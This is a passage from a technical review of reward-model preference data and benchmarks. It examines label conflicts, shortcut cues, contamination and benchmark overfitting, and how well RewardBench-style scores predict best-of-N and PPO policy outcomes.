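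Annotators disagree in the data that developers mix. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several preference datasets with an independent reward model, which often gave the higher score to the response marked as rejected, notably in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. That alone doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong. Driss and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on about 156,000 votes from Chatbot Arena users. On science, math and coding pairs judged by qualified annotators or automatic checks, its loss was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 from giving every response the same score. Learning a separate weight for each vote, with the technical pairs as the target, cut the loss to 0.557. The votes were the same, so many of them must have been pulling the model away from the technical standard.

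### Refusals, style and other cues

A reward model can also learn to favor a feature that usually accompanies the better response in one source, then favor it where it doesn't indicate quality. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a third on only its helpfulness pairs, a third on only its harmlessness pairs, and a third on both.

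| RewardBench subset | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest Should Refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest Should Respond | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Refusals Dangerous | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

A score of 5.8%, far below the 50% expected by chance, means that the model consistently prefers the wrong response. The harmlessness-only models appear to have learned to score refusals higher whatever the prompt, and the helpfulness-only models to score them lower. Models trained on both parts do worse on each half of XSTest than the specialist for that half, but they rank more items correctly overall, about 72% compared with 61% for helpfulness alone and 41% for harmlessness alone.

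The last two rows reverse in the same way, although neither subset is about safety. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers, such as those in LLMBar. The 17.8% on AlpacaEval Easy suggests a simpler explanation. These models may give lower scores to full, eager answers everywhere, which would raise their accuracy on LLMBar and lower it on AlpacaEval. LLMBar belongs to RewardBench's Chat Hard category and AlpacaEval to Chat, so this one tendency could raise the Chat Hard score while lowering the Chat score.

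Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. About half of the neurons most active on helpfulness data are also among the most active on harmlessness data, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the models trained on both parts lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the unshared ones lowered it by about a point at most. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each kind of specialist into these mixed models. On safety tasks, activity from the two specialists mostly moved accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero, so the evidence for a conflict there is weak. The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even on items they ranked correctly, as expected from the formula for Δ when labels conflict.

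How far this extends to larger reward models is uncertain. The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out pairs trailed the average of the two specialists by 6 points at 135 million parameters and by only 1 point at 1.7 billion. In the GPT-2 family, the gap did not shrink as the models got larger.

Style has much the same effect as refusals. In the 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than InternLM2-20B-Reward on RM-Bench's easy items (92.4 against 79.4), where style favours the correct response, but lower on the hard items (45.5 against 62.8), where style favours the incorrect one.

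Selecting data for one category can strengthen such a cue. Driss and colleagues tried methods that keep only the training pairs with the greatest estimated benefit for technical questions. When those methods kept a small share of the data, the chosen responses tended to be long, and the loss on technical questions rose sharply. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to use length as a shortcut and failed badly where the shorter answer was better.

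The Skywork mix contains an even simpler shortcut. About 30% of the mix is Magpie Ultra pairs, mostly math and code. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that every rejected response in these pairs contains a stray formatting marker that no chosen response has. The rejected responses also tend to run over several turns, while the chosen ones have a single turn. A model can therefore separate the pairs without checking any math. Once it does, their gradients shrink towards zero and it learns almost nothing more from most of them. This may be why the Skywork mix has no consistent lead over the Tulu mix on RewardBench 2's Math category, even though more than a third of its pairs are math.

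A source can also resemble a test in how it was built. For Focus, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly and used answers to the altered prompts as the incorrect responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a training mixture of 82,000 pairs in which some rejected responses come from a strong model answering a slightly off-topic prompt, an approach inspired by OffsetBias. A reward model can learn the contrast that Focus tests from pairs like these, but it learns little about whether a claim is true. OffsetBias makes up a tenth of the Skywork mix, so it could explain much of the Focus gain, though Malik and colleagues didn't train a model without it.

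### Dilution and lost volume

The Skywork team cut Magpie because they feared it would dilute the smaller sources. Such dilution isn't inevitable, since Skywork's Focus gain largely survived at 23% of the weight in the pooled mixes. Malik and colleagues also found that combining the two mixes in full improved reward models, while sampling them down made the models worse.

Dilution does more harm when the larger source has poorer labels. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 pairs labelled by people with 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, all from the same pool of conversations. The combination did no better than the human labels alone when the sources were weighted equally, but it did better than either source when the weights were learned, so the Gemini labels contained useful information that equal weighting had failed to use.

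Cutting the larger source is also risky, because some categories need more data than others. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained Gemma 2 2B on all of the Skywork mix, on a random tenth and on the hardest tenth. They measured difficulty using the implicit rewards of a separate DPO-trained model. The hardest pairs were those where the chosen response's reward exceeded the rejected one's by the least, or was lower.

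| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77,000 | 86.0 | 68.9 | 80.1 | 83.5 |
| Random 10% | 86.6 | 64.3 | 77.8 | 63.4 |
| Hardest 10% | 88.0 | 77.9 | 84.5 | 61.4 |

Most of the drop in Reasoning between the first and last rows comes from having less data, since the random tenth loses almost as much. The gains in Chat Hard and Safety come from selecting hard pairs. On RLHFlow data, however, most of the Reasoning drop comes from the selection. A random tenth lowers the score only from 77.2 to 75.6, while the hardest tenth lowers it to 69.9.

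Qi and colleagues improved Safety by favouring hard pairs, whereas the Skywork team had protected general preference by discarding them. The two results are compatible because Qi and colleagues selected from the finished Skywork mix. Its adversarial safety pairs had already passed the Skywork team's filter, so an earlier reward model could rank even the hardest safety pairs.

### Raising every category at once

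The trade-offs between categories aren't fixed. The 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores higher than its 2024 predecessor in all six RewardBench 2 categories. Factuality, the weak point of the older data, rose from 69.9 to 84.6, and precise instruction following rose from 42.5 to 66.2. Safety and Focus, already above 93, gained 2 to 3 points each.

The newer recipe changed both the amount of data and its quality, so this comparison can't separate their effects. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels on the discarded pairs and put them back, scores rose again in every category, from 0.6 points for Safety to 5.5 for Math. More data may account for part of that gain, although adding uncurated pairs had brought no improvement.

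## Whether a higher benchmark score reflects a better reward model

A developer who tunes a data mixture against RewardBench compares every candidate on the same 2,985 items. The winning score may be high because the reward model ranks responses better in general, or because the developer kept choosing mixtures that suited those particular items. The latter is overfitting to the benchmark, and it can happen even when the training data contains no test items.

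### Overfitting by selection

Suppose a developer tries K mixtures, and all of them give reward models with the same true accuracy a, meaning accuracy over all the items that the benchmark's designers might have written. On the items they did write, the scores differ by luck. The expected score of the best candidate is roughly

a + s √(1 − ρ) m_K.

Here s is the standard error of one model's score, and ρ is the fraction of the error variance that all candidates share because the same items are hard for all of them. The factor m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

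For a model with the category scores of Skywork's 2024 Llama model, s is about 0.56 points on the four-category mean. If ρ is one half, the best of 20 equally good mixtures scores about 0.7 points too high. The Llama model gained the same amount when the Skywork team filtered its 378,000 pairs down to 82,000, so selection could explain that whole gain. The 5.6-point lead over RLHFlow's mixture is far too large to explain this way. Single categories are noisier than the mean, and the same calculation gives about 2 points on Chat Hard.

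A longer test reduces this kind of luck, but it still contains patterns that come from how it was designed, such as the off-topic rejected responses in Chat Hard and the boxed answers in some math items. If a data mixture teaches a model to spot these patterns, the model would also score well on new items of the same design, but it might rank a policy's ordinary responses no better than before.

Selection also carries over between teams, because a developer who starts from the Skywork mixture inherits choices that had already done well on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the benchmark's top 20 models share a base model or have very similar training data.

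Contamination, the overlap of training prompts with test prompts, is a separate problem. A developer can search the data for overlapping prompts and delete them, but this doesn't correct for selection, since the developer still chose the mixture by its benchmark score.

### Contamination in the Skywork mixture

While the Skywork team was writing up its 2024 models, RewardBench's maintainers warned the team that about 5,000 prompts in Magpie Ultra might overlap with the benchmark. They suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated Magpie Ultra, had been trained on the test prompts. Some RewardBench prompts also come from older public collections, such as Alpaca, that many developers train on.

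The maintainers' script flags a training prompt that shares an n-gram, here a run of 7 to 13 consecutive words, with a RewardBench prompt. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own mixture (v0.1), a cleaned version (v0.2), RLHFlow's Preference 700K and Nectar, another popular preference dataset.

| Training data | Flagged training prompts | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
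| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 445 | 460 |

To make v0.2, the team deleted the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000 pairs. The number of flagged training prompts fell by 92%, but the number of matched RewardBench prompts fell by only 32%, because scattered matches remained in other sources. The matching method also misses paraphrases and flags stock phrases. When the team screened its much larger 2025 collection for 13-word matches, about 23% of the flagged samples were false positives.

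If the overlap had inflated the scores, retraining on v0.2 should have lowered them, but both averages rose. As a further check, the last column below gives the mean score on the other six of the seven benchmarks in the team's 2025 results.

| Model and data | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 66.4 |
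| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, v0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 | 67.4 |

It isn't very surprising that the overlap didn't help. The Magpie Ultra pairs shared prompts with RewardBench, but Llama wrote their responses and ArmoRM chose between them. Training on these pairs therefore exposed a reward model to the shared prompts without showing it which of RewardBench's two responses was correct.

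That explains why the scores didn't fall, but not why they rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflict with the ones RewardBench measures. They found nothing unusual in the prompts and left the responses for later work. They also retrained on a version of the data with no flagged prompts and got almost the same scores, but this removed only a few hundred more pairs, so it was unlikely to change much.

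Several simpler explanations also fit. The retraining added early stopping, with a small validation set from Magpie, so the data may not have been the only change. The deletion also removed nearly a fifth of Magpie Ultra, the source that did worst when the team later trained on each dataset alone. Deleting 5,000 Magpie Ultra pairs at random might have raised the scores just as much, but the team didn't try it. The gains of 0.6 and 0.5 points, with one training run each, are also about the size of the sampling error in comparing two models.

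The category scores are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues write that every category except Chat improved, but this is true only of the Llama model. On Gemma, Chat rose slightly and Chat Hard fell by 1.5 points. On the six other benchmarks, the Gemma model gained 0.8 points and the Llama model lost 1.3, with nearly all of the loss on RM-Bench. So the cleaning had no consistent effect on general accuracy. The case is good evidence that overlap was not giving these two models a large advantage, but it is weak evidence for any other conclusion.

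### The models that Skywork held back

After releasing its 2024 models, the team filtered the mixture again, by hand and with several language models, and kept 66,000 pairs. The retrained Gemma model scored 96.3 on RewardBench, and the retrained Llama model scored 94.9. Adding 20,000 Magpie pairs that the team had earlier thrown out raised the scores to 96.8 and 95.5.

Gemma's score rose from 93.8 to 96.8, eliminating almost half of the remaining errors. A lucky pick among 20 mixtures would add less than a point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain could still come from a closer fit to RewardBench's own conventions, because each round of filtering gave the team another chance to move the data towards them. Liu and colleagues did not release these models, saying that they needed more testing in RLHF. They could not tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or "genuinely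 improved reward signals".

### Results on newer tests

A test that developers have not yet tuned against can help distinguish a better reward model from one that overfits the benchmark. Part of the 20-point drop on RewardBench 2 comes from its format, which requires choosing the best of four responses instead of the better of two. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the cleaned Skywork Llama model on pairs only. The model scored 79.7 on RewardBench 2 this way, compared with 71.8 in the usual format and about 93 on the first RewardBench. The format therefore seems to account for about 8 points of this model's 21-point drop. The other 13 could come from harder items, overfitting or both.

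Changes in the models' ranking are more informative. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the two PPE tests in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and checked them against policies trained with nine reward models. For PPE Correctness, they took prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers and had a language model answer each prompt 32 times. They then paired correct responses with incorrect ones from the same model, so the errors are ones the model made without being asked to. Random scoring would give 0.50.

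The table lists six reward models in order of their RewardBench scores. The last column gives the results the Skywork team got when it repeated the test in 2025.

| Reward model | RewardBench | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | PPE mean | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 93.8 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.601 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 92.5 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.603 |
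| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.61 | – |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.606 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.630 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.4 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.641 |

The ranking of the models on PPE Correctness is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking on RewardBench. The RewardBench leader comes last on PPE Correctness, 5 points behind the much smaller model from the same family.

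The reversal is smaller than it looks. In the retest, the two Skywork models score almost the same, so the 27B model's poor result was probably partly due to how one of the teams ran it. OffsetBias comes first only because of its coding score. Without MBPP-Plus, every model except the 27B one averages between 0.62 and 0.64. PPE Correctness also leaves out safety and open-ended chat, where a better reward model could have an advantage. Even so, a 4-point lead on RewardBench came with no advantage in recognising correct answers, although Reasoning is one of RewardBench's four categories.

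*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. For example, FsfairX, an older 8B model, scores 84.7 on RewardBench, 9 points below Skywork's 27B model. But averaged over RM-Bench, RMB, JudgeBench and the two PPE tests, FsfairX scores 65.0 and the Skywork model 64.7.

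Some developers modified the loss or architecture of the Skywork Gemma model and raised its RewardBench score without improving it overall. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.0 on RewardBench and 71.0 on the seven-benchmark average, while the cleaned Skywork model scores 94.3 and 71.2. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on RewardBench but only 54.8 on PPE Correctness, and close to 50% on PPE's human votes and on RMB. The last two scores are so low for a model that scores 76.7 on RewardBench 2 that it may have been run incorrectly.

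### How closely the benchmarks agree

Malik and colleagues report much closer agreement. They tested 17 of their own reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two PPE tests, and every pair of benchmarks had a correlation between 0.89 and 0.98. They found that scores on the two RewardBench versions match less closely among other developers' models than among their own. They read this as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version.

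However, three of the 17 models are controls that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels. The worst of them scores 21.9 on RewardBench and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. Any reasonable test would put such models at the bottom, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation by themselves. The table shows RewardBench's correlations with the other benchmarks without the three controls, and among 23 earlier Bradley–Terry models that the Skywork team tested (excluding QRM-Gemma-2-27B). The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

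| RewardBench compared with | All 17 models | Without the 3 controls | 23 outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PPE human votes | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Without the controls, the two groups look similar. In both, RewardBench correlates well with its successor, moderately with PPE Correctness, and hardly at all with human votes. The correlation between the two RewardBench versions is only slightly weaker among the outside models, so these figures give little support to metric capture. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the benchmarks measuring different things, which matters more once the models are all fairly good. But with only 14 and 23 models, the correlations are imprecise, and the 14 differ by only 4 points on human votes.

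A large difference on RewardBench is therefore still informative. A model at 55 is almost certainly worse than one at 80. Among models above 90, where developers now compare mixtures, another point or two does little to predict scores on the other benchmarks.

### Room left on RewardBench 2

Higher scores can also reflect real progress. The Skywork team ran its early data ablations for the 2025 models before RewardBench 2 existed, so it could not have used that benchmark to choose data at that stage. The finished 8B model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, 11 points above the team's original Llama model.

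The experimental version with the label-swapped pairs scored 86.5 overall, 13.5 points below the maximum. It scored 99.2 on Focus and 97.3 on Safety, so those two categories together account for only 0.6 of the missing points. Precise instruction following, at 67.8, accounts for 5.4. The best reward models have therefore practically saturated two of the six categories, but not the benchmark as a whole.

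Large general-purpose models acting as judges may be nearer the benchmark's ceiling. Zhang and colleagues report scores of 92.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. However, they tested both on pairs, and the Skywork Llama model scored about 8 points higher in that format.

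## How well category scores predict the matching skills of a policy

A developer who changes the mixture to raise the Math score hopes that the policy will answer more math problems correctly. Best-of-N sampling is the easiest way to check this, because the policy stays fixed and only the reward model's choices vary.

### 113 reward models choosing for one policy

Malik and colleagues ran this check on 113 reward models with a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tasks:

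- GSM8K and MATH, with school and competition math;
- HumanEval+, with short programming problems;
- BIG-Bench Hard, with reasoning puzzles;
- IFEval, with instructions that a program can check;
- PopQA, with factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects;
- AlpacaEval 2, with open-ended requests and a language model as judge.

The team graded the responses that each reward model chose. The average grade over the seven tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average RewardBench 2 score, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relation. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly drawn reward models would also choose better responses about 84% of the time. The odds are much closer to even when two models have nearly equal scores, as they usually do when a developer compares two versions of a mixture.

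The wide range of scores also raises the correlation, as it did in the comparison of benchmarks. Among the team's own 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without the three reversed-label controls.

### Which categories predict which tasks

Malik and colleagues also correlated scores in each category with performance on each task. Factuality scores predict performance on the widest range of tasks, which they explain by saying that spotting hallucinations helps a reward model in many fields. The result is a little surprising, because over half of the Factuality data uses errors that a language model was told to make. Reward models spot those errors more easily than unprompted ones, which are the only kind in best-of-N samples.

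Math is the category that most clearly predicts its matching skill. Its score strongly predicts results on GSM8K and MATH, and also on HumanEval+. IFEval and PopQA, which seem to be the natural counterparts of precise instruction following and Factuality, correlate more weakly with the benchmark. They also correlate less with the other tasks, so Malik and colleagues suspect that they depend on skills more separate from the rest.

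Focus and Ties scores predict little. None of the seven tasks tests those skills directly, and the team warns against concluding that they don't matter. Focus may also predict little because of how its items are built. In one item, the user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the incorrect responses discuss the bomb's effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. If a policy rarely goes off topic in this way, all 16 of its responses pass the test and the reward model's skill at Focus makes no difference. The tasks don't test Safety either, since none of them rewards a refusal.

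These correlations come from comparing reward models, many of which differ in size and base model as well as in data. Larger reward models tend to do better at most things, so a high Math score can predict good coding results just because a stronger model does better at both. Adding math pairs to the mixture might therefore raise the Math score without improving the coding results.

### Why the policy had to be weak

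Tulu 3 8B SFT is a checkpoint taken before any preference training. Malik and colleagues also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but found that they performed too well for the experiment.

If a share p of the responses to a prompt are correct, choosing at random succeeds with probability p, while a perfect reward model succeeds whenever at least one response is correct. A reward model can therefore improve on random choice by at most 1 − p. That is 50 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 5 at p = 0.95, which leaves little room to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one. With the stronger policies, reward models' results on different tasks also stopped correlating with each other, so no single benchmark score could have predicted them all.

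The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that still makes many mistakes on fairly standard tasks. Developers more often want to improve a policy that has already been through preference training. Such a policy would have more chances to fail on harder tasks, but its remaining mistakes may be subtler. The experiment doesn't show whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model catches those subtler mistakes.

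### Scoring policies against a known reward

Open-ended prompts have no answer key that gives the true quality of a response, so *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) treated one reward model's scores as the true quality.

The researchers started from about 112,000 preference pairs drawn from eight public sources, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They made ten versions of this dataset, each with a different share of its labels flipped at random, and trained a reward model on each version. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gives 90 pairings. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that it ranks the same way as the true reward.

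Next, the team optimized a policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, for each of the ten reward models. They did this once with best-of-N, using N = 1,280, and once with PPO, with no KL penalty. The prompts were the 2,733 distinct ones in RewardBench. To measure how much a policy loses by following a proxy, they used what they call the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = ( J\*(π_proxy) − J\*(π_0) ) / ( J\*(π_true) − J\*(π_0) ).

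J\*(π) is the average true reward of the responses from policy π. The starting policy is π_0, while π_proxy and π_true are the policies optimized for the proxy and for the true reward, with the same settings. Suppose π_0 averages 1.0, π_true averages 3.0, and π_proxy averages 2.5. The ratio is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, so optimizing for the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from optimizing for the true reward. Despite its name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative ratio means that optimizing for the proxy made the policy worse than π_0.

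Spearman's rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two rankings agree on the order of a pair, was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. This means the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

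Best-of-N may be more predictable because it changes the policy's output less. It only selects from responses the policy already produces, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses that were very unlikely before. When Wen and colleagues limited that movement with KL penalties, the correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 at a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. However, the main experiment had the same nominal settings as the run with no penalty, and its correlation was 0.61, so differences of about 0.1 between these correlations may be noise.

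### Accuracy and results by category

Wen and colleagues then split the accuracy and the outcome by category, dividing RewardBench's Reasoning into code and math. They measured accuracy here on newly sampled responses to the RewardBench prompts. Each cell below gives the Spearman correlation for best-of-N, followed by the one for PPO.

| Outcome on | Chat accuracy | Chat Hard accuracy | Code accuracy | Math accuracy | Safety accuracy |
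|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.53 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Chat Hard prompts | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.68 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| Code prompts | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.46 |
| Math prompts | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.31 |
| Safety prompts | 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.53 |

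With best-of-N, category scores predict their matching skills better, on average, than they predict other skills. The five matching cells, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, average 0.65, and the other twenty average 0.52. Code accuracy is the best predictor of code outcomes, and math accuracy is the best predictor of math outcomes, but Chat accuracy is the worst predictor of chat outcomes.

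With PPO, the advantage nearly vanishes, with averages of 0.41 for the matching cells and 0.38 for the rest. Safety accuracy is the best predictor of the outcome in every category except code. Math accuracy, which correlated at 0.61 with math outcomes under best-of-N, correlates with them at only 0.15. (A math outcome here is the true reward's average score on responses to math prompts. It doesn't count correct answers.)

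Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. In best-of-N, the response chosen for a math prompt depends only on the reward model's scores for that prompt's candidates. PPO, however, updates a single set of parameters using the rewards from every prompt. If the reward model gives higher rewards to long, cautious answers in chat, the policy may learn to write that way in general, which will change its math answers too, even if the reward model scores math answers accurately.

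The Math row of the table supports this idea. The correlation for Math accuracy fell by three quarters from best-of-N to PPO, while the four for other categories hardly changed, averaging 0.29 under best-of-N and 0.25 under PPO. If PPO had only made the math outcomes noisier, all five correlations should have shrunk. Wen and colleagues did not run PPO on math prompts alone, which would test the idea directly by showing whether the correlation recovers.

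Their results also suggest another possible reason. They sorted responses by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The sets that best predicted best-of-N results paired a middling response with a poor one, while those that best predicted PPO results paired a very good response with a middling one. PPO optimizes the policy hard enough that its responses end up near the top of the ranking, so the reward model's accuracy there matters most. A reward model could reliably tell a decent math solution from a bad one and still rank the best solutions poorly. Taking the test responses from the policy itself did not help consistently. It lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

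The main experiment also favored RewardBench, since the team measured accuracy and optimized the policies on the same prompts. To test the effect of this overlap, they had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same kind. Rewording had less effect on the correlation for best-of-N, but for PPO the Spearman correlation kept falling as the share grew. A developer's training prompts usually differ from the benchmark's by much more than wording, so 0.61 is probably too high for PPO in practice.

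### A benchmark with six reward models

The more recent *Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. It contains 2,830 pairs in which one response meets a user's own criteria and the other, though also well written, ignores them. To validate the benchmark, they used six reward models to guide a small policy, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, with best-of-16 and with PPO. Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. For two earlier sets of personalized test data, the correlations were 0.14 or lower.

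The results don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The least accurate of the six, a 1.8B InternLM2 model, produced the second-best results with both methods. Leaving it out raises the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, so a single model largely determines the result. The team's narrow confidence intervals describe how precisely it measured each model's accuracy and can't make up for having so few models.

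### When only the training data change

None of these results directly shows what happens when a developer changes source weights. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment differ in how many of their training labels were randomly flipped. Random flips affect every source alike, so a proxy trained on noisier labels tends to get worse in all categories, whereas a new mixture often raises one category and lowers another.

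Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks the better response's lead without reversing it, as long as most labels remain correct. Reweighting sources whose labels conflict can reverse the order, so the reward model consistently rewards the opposite behaviour.

Wen and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to mixture tuning. They divided their data into ten parts and trained ten reward models, the first on one part, the second on two, and so on. They compared these with reward models trained on the same data but built on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation between accuracy and best-of-N results was much lower for the models that differed in data, which the team attributes to their very similar accuracies. Candidate mixtures in a tuning loop usually have similar scores too.

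Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, varied the data source itself. They used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from one source: HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena or Nectar. They then tested four policies, each trained by PPO with one of these reward models, on math, code and safety. Scores in the matching RM-Bench categories correlated with the policies' results at 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each field, and neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The team also had to choose which RM-Bench score to use in each field: accuracy on the hard items for math and safety, but on items with matched styles for code, because code responses tend to look alike. In a separate best-of-N test with Tulu 2 13B, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores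 brought larger gains on HumanEval and MATH.

The most useful comparison for mixtures is in the detailed results from Malik and colleagues, which include four reward models built on Tulu 8B SFT. All four were trained for one epoch with the same learning rate, so they differ mainly in their data.

| Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| Tulu, second run | 59.1 | 53.0 |
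| Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| Both | 67.9 | 53.8 |

Replacing Tulu data with Skywork data raises the benchmark score by about 6 points and lowers the best-of-N score by about 4. That drop is large compared with the range of best-of-N scores among the 14 reward models trained without reversed labels (48.0 to 56.4), and it is several times the gap between the two Tulu runs. A second epoch on the Skywork data brings the best-of-N score only to 50.0. One of the controls trained on reversed labels has a best-of-N score of 49.8, although it scores just 42.0 on RewardBench 2.

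The trade-off between the two mixes explains much of this. Skywork data raises scores on Focus and Safety, which the seven tasks don't measure, and lowers the score on Factuality, the category that best predicts performance on those tasks. In these one-epoch runs, averaging only Factuality and Math would have ranked the two models correctly, with 66.3 for the first Tulu model and 62.1 for the Skywork model. A developer who mainly needs a safer policy might still prefer the Skywork model.

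The Tulu data may also have had an advantage that no category score measures. Some of its responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that generated the best-of-N candidates, so training on it exposed reward models to that policy's typical answers. Pooling the two mixes kept that advantage and most of Skywork's benchmark gains. But the pooled model scores 8 points higher than the first Tulu model on RewardBench 2 and only 0.2 points higher in best-of-N.

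## What higher-scoring reward models do to policies trained on their rewards

A developer who tunes a data mixture usually wants a policy that writes better responses, which best-of-N can't provide. In two studies with PPO, decent reward models produced about equally good policies across a wide range of RewardBench scores, and some of the highest-scoring models produced worse ones. Other experiments, with different training methods and tests, found clear gains from higher-scoring reward models.

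### A wider mixture and no better policy

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and PRM800K (a set of human-labelled math solutions). Both started from Tulu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on example answers. They also built a 70B version of each.

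The policy was also Tulu 2 13B. The team trained a copy of it with each reward model, using PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, and tested the copies on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
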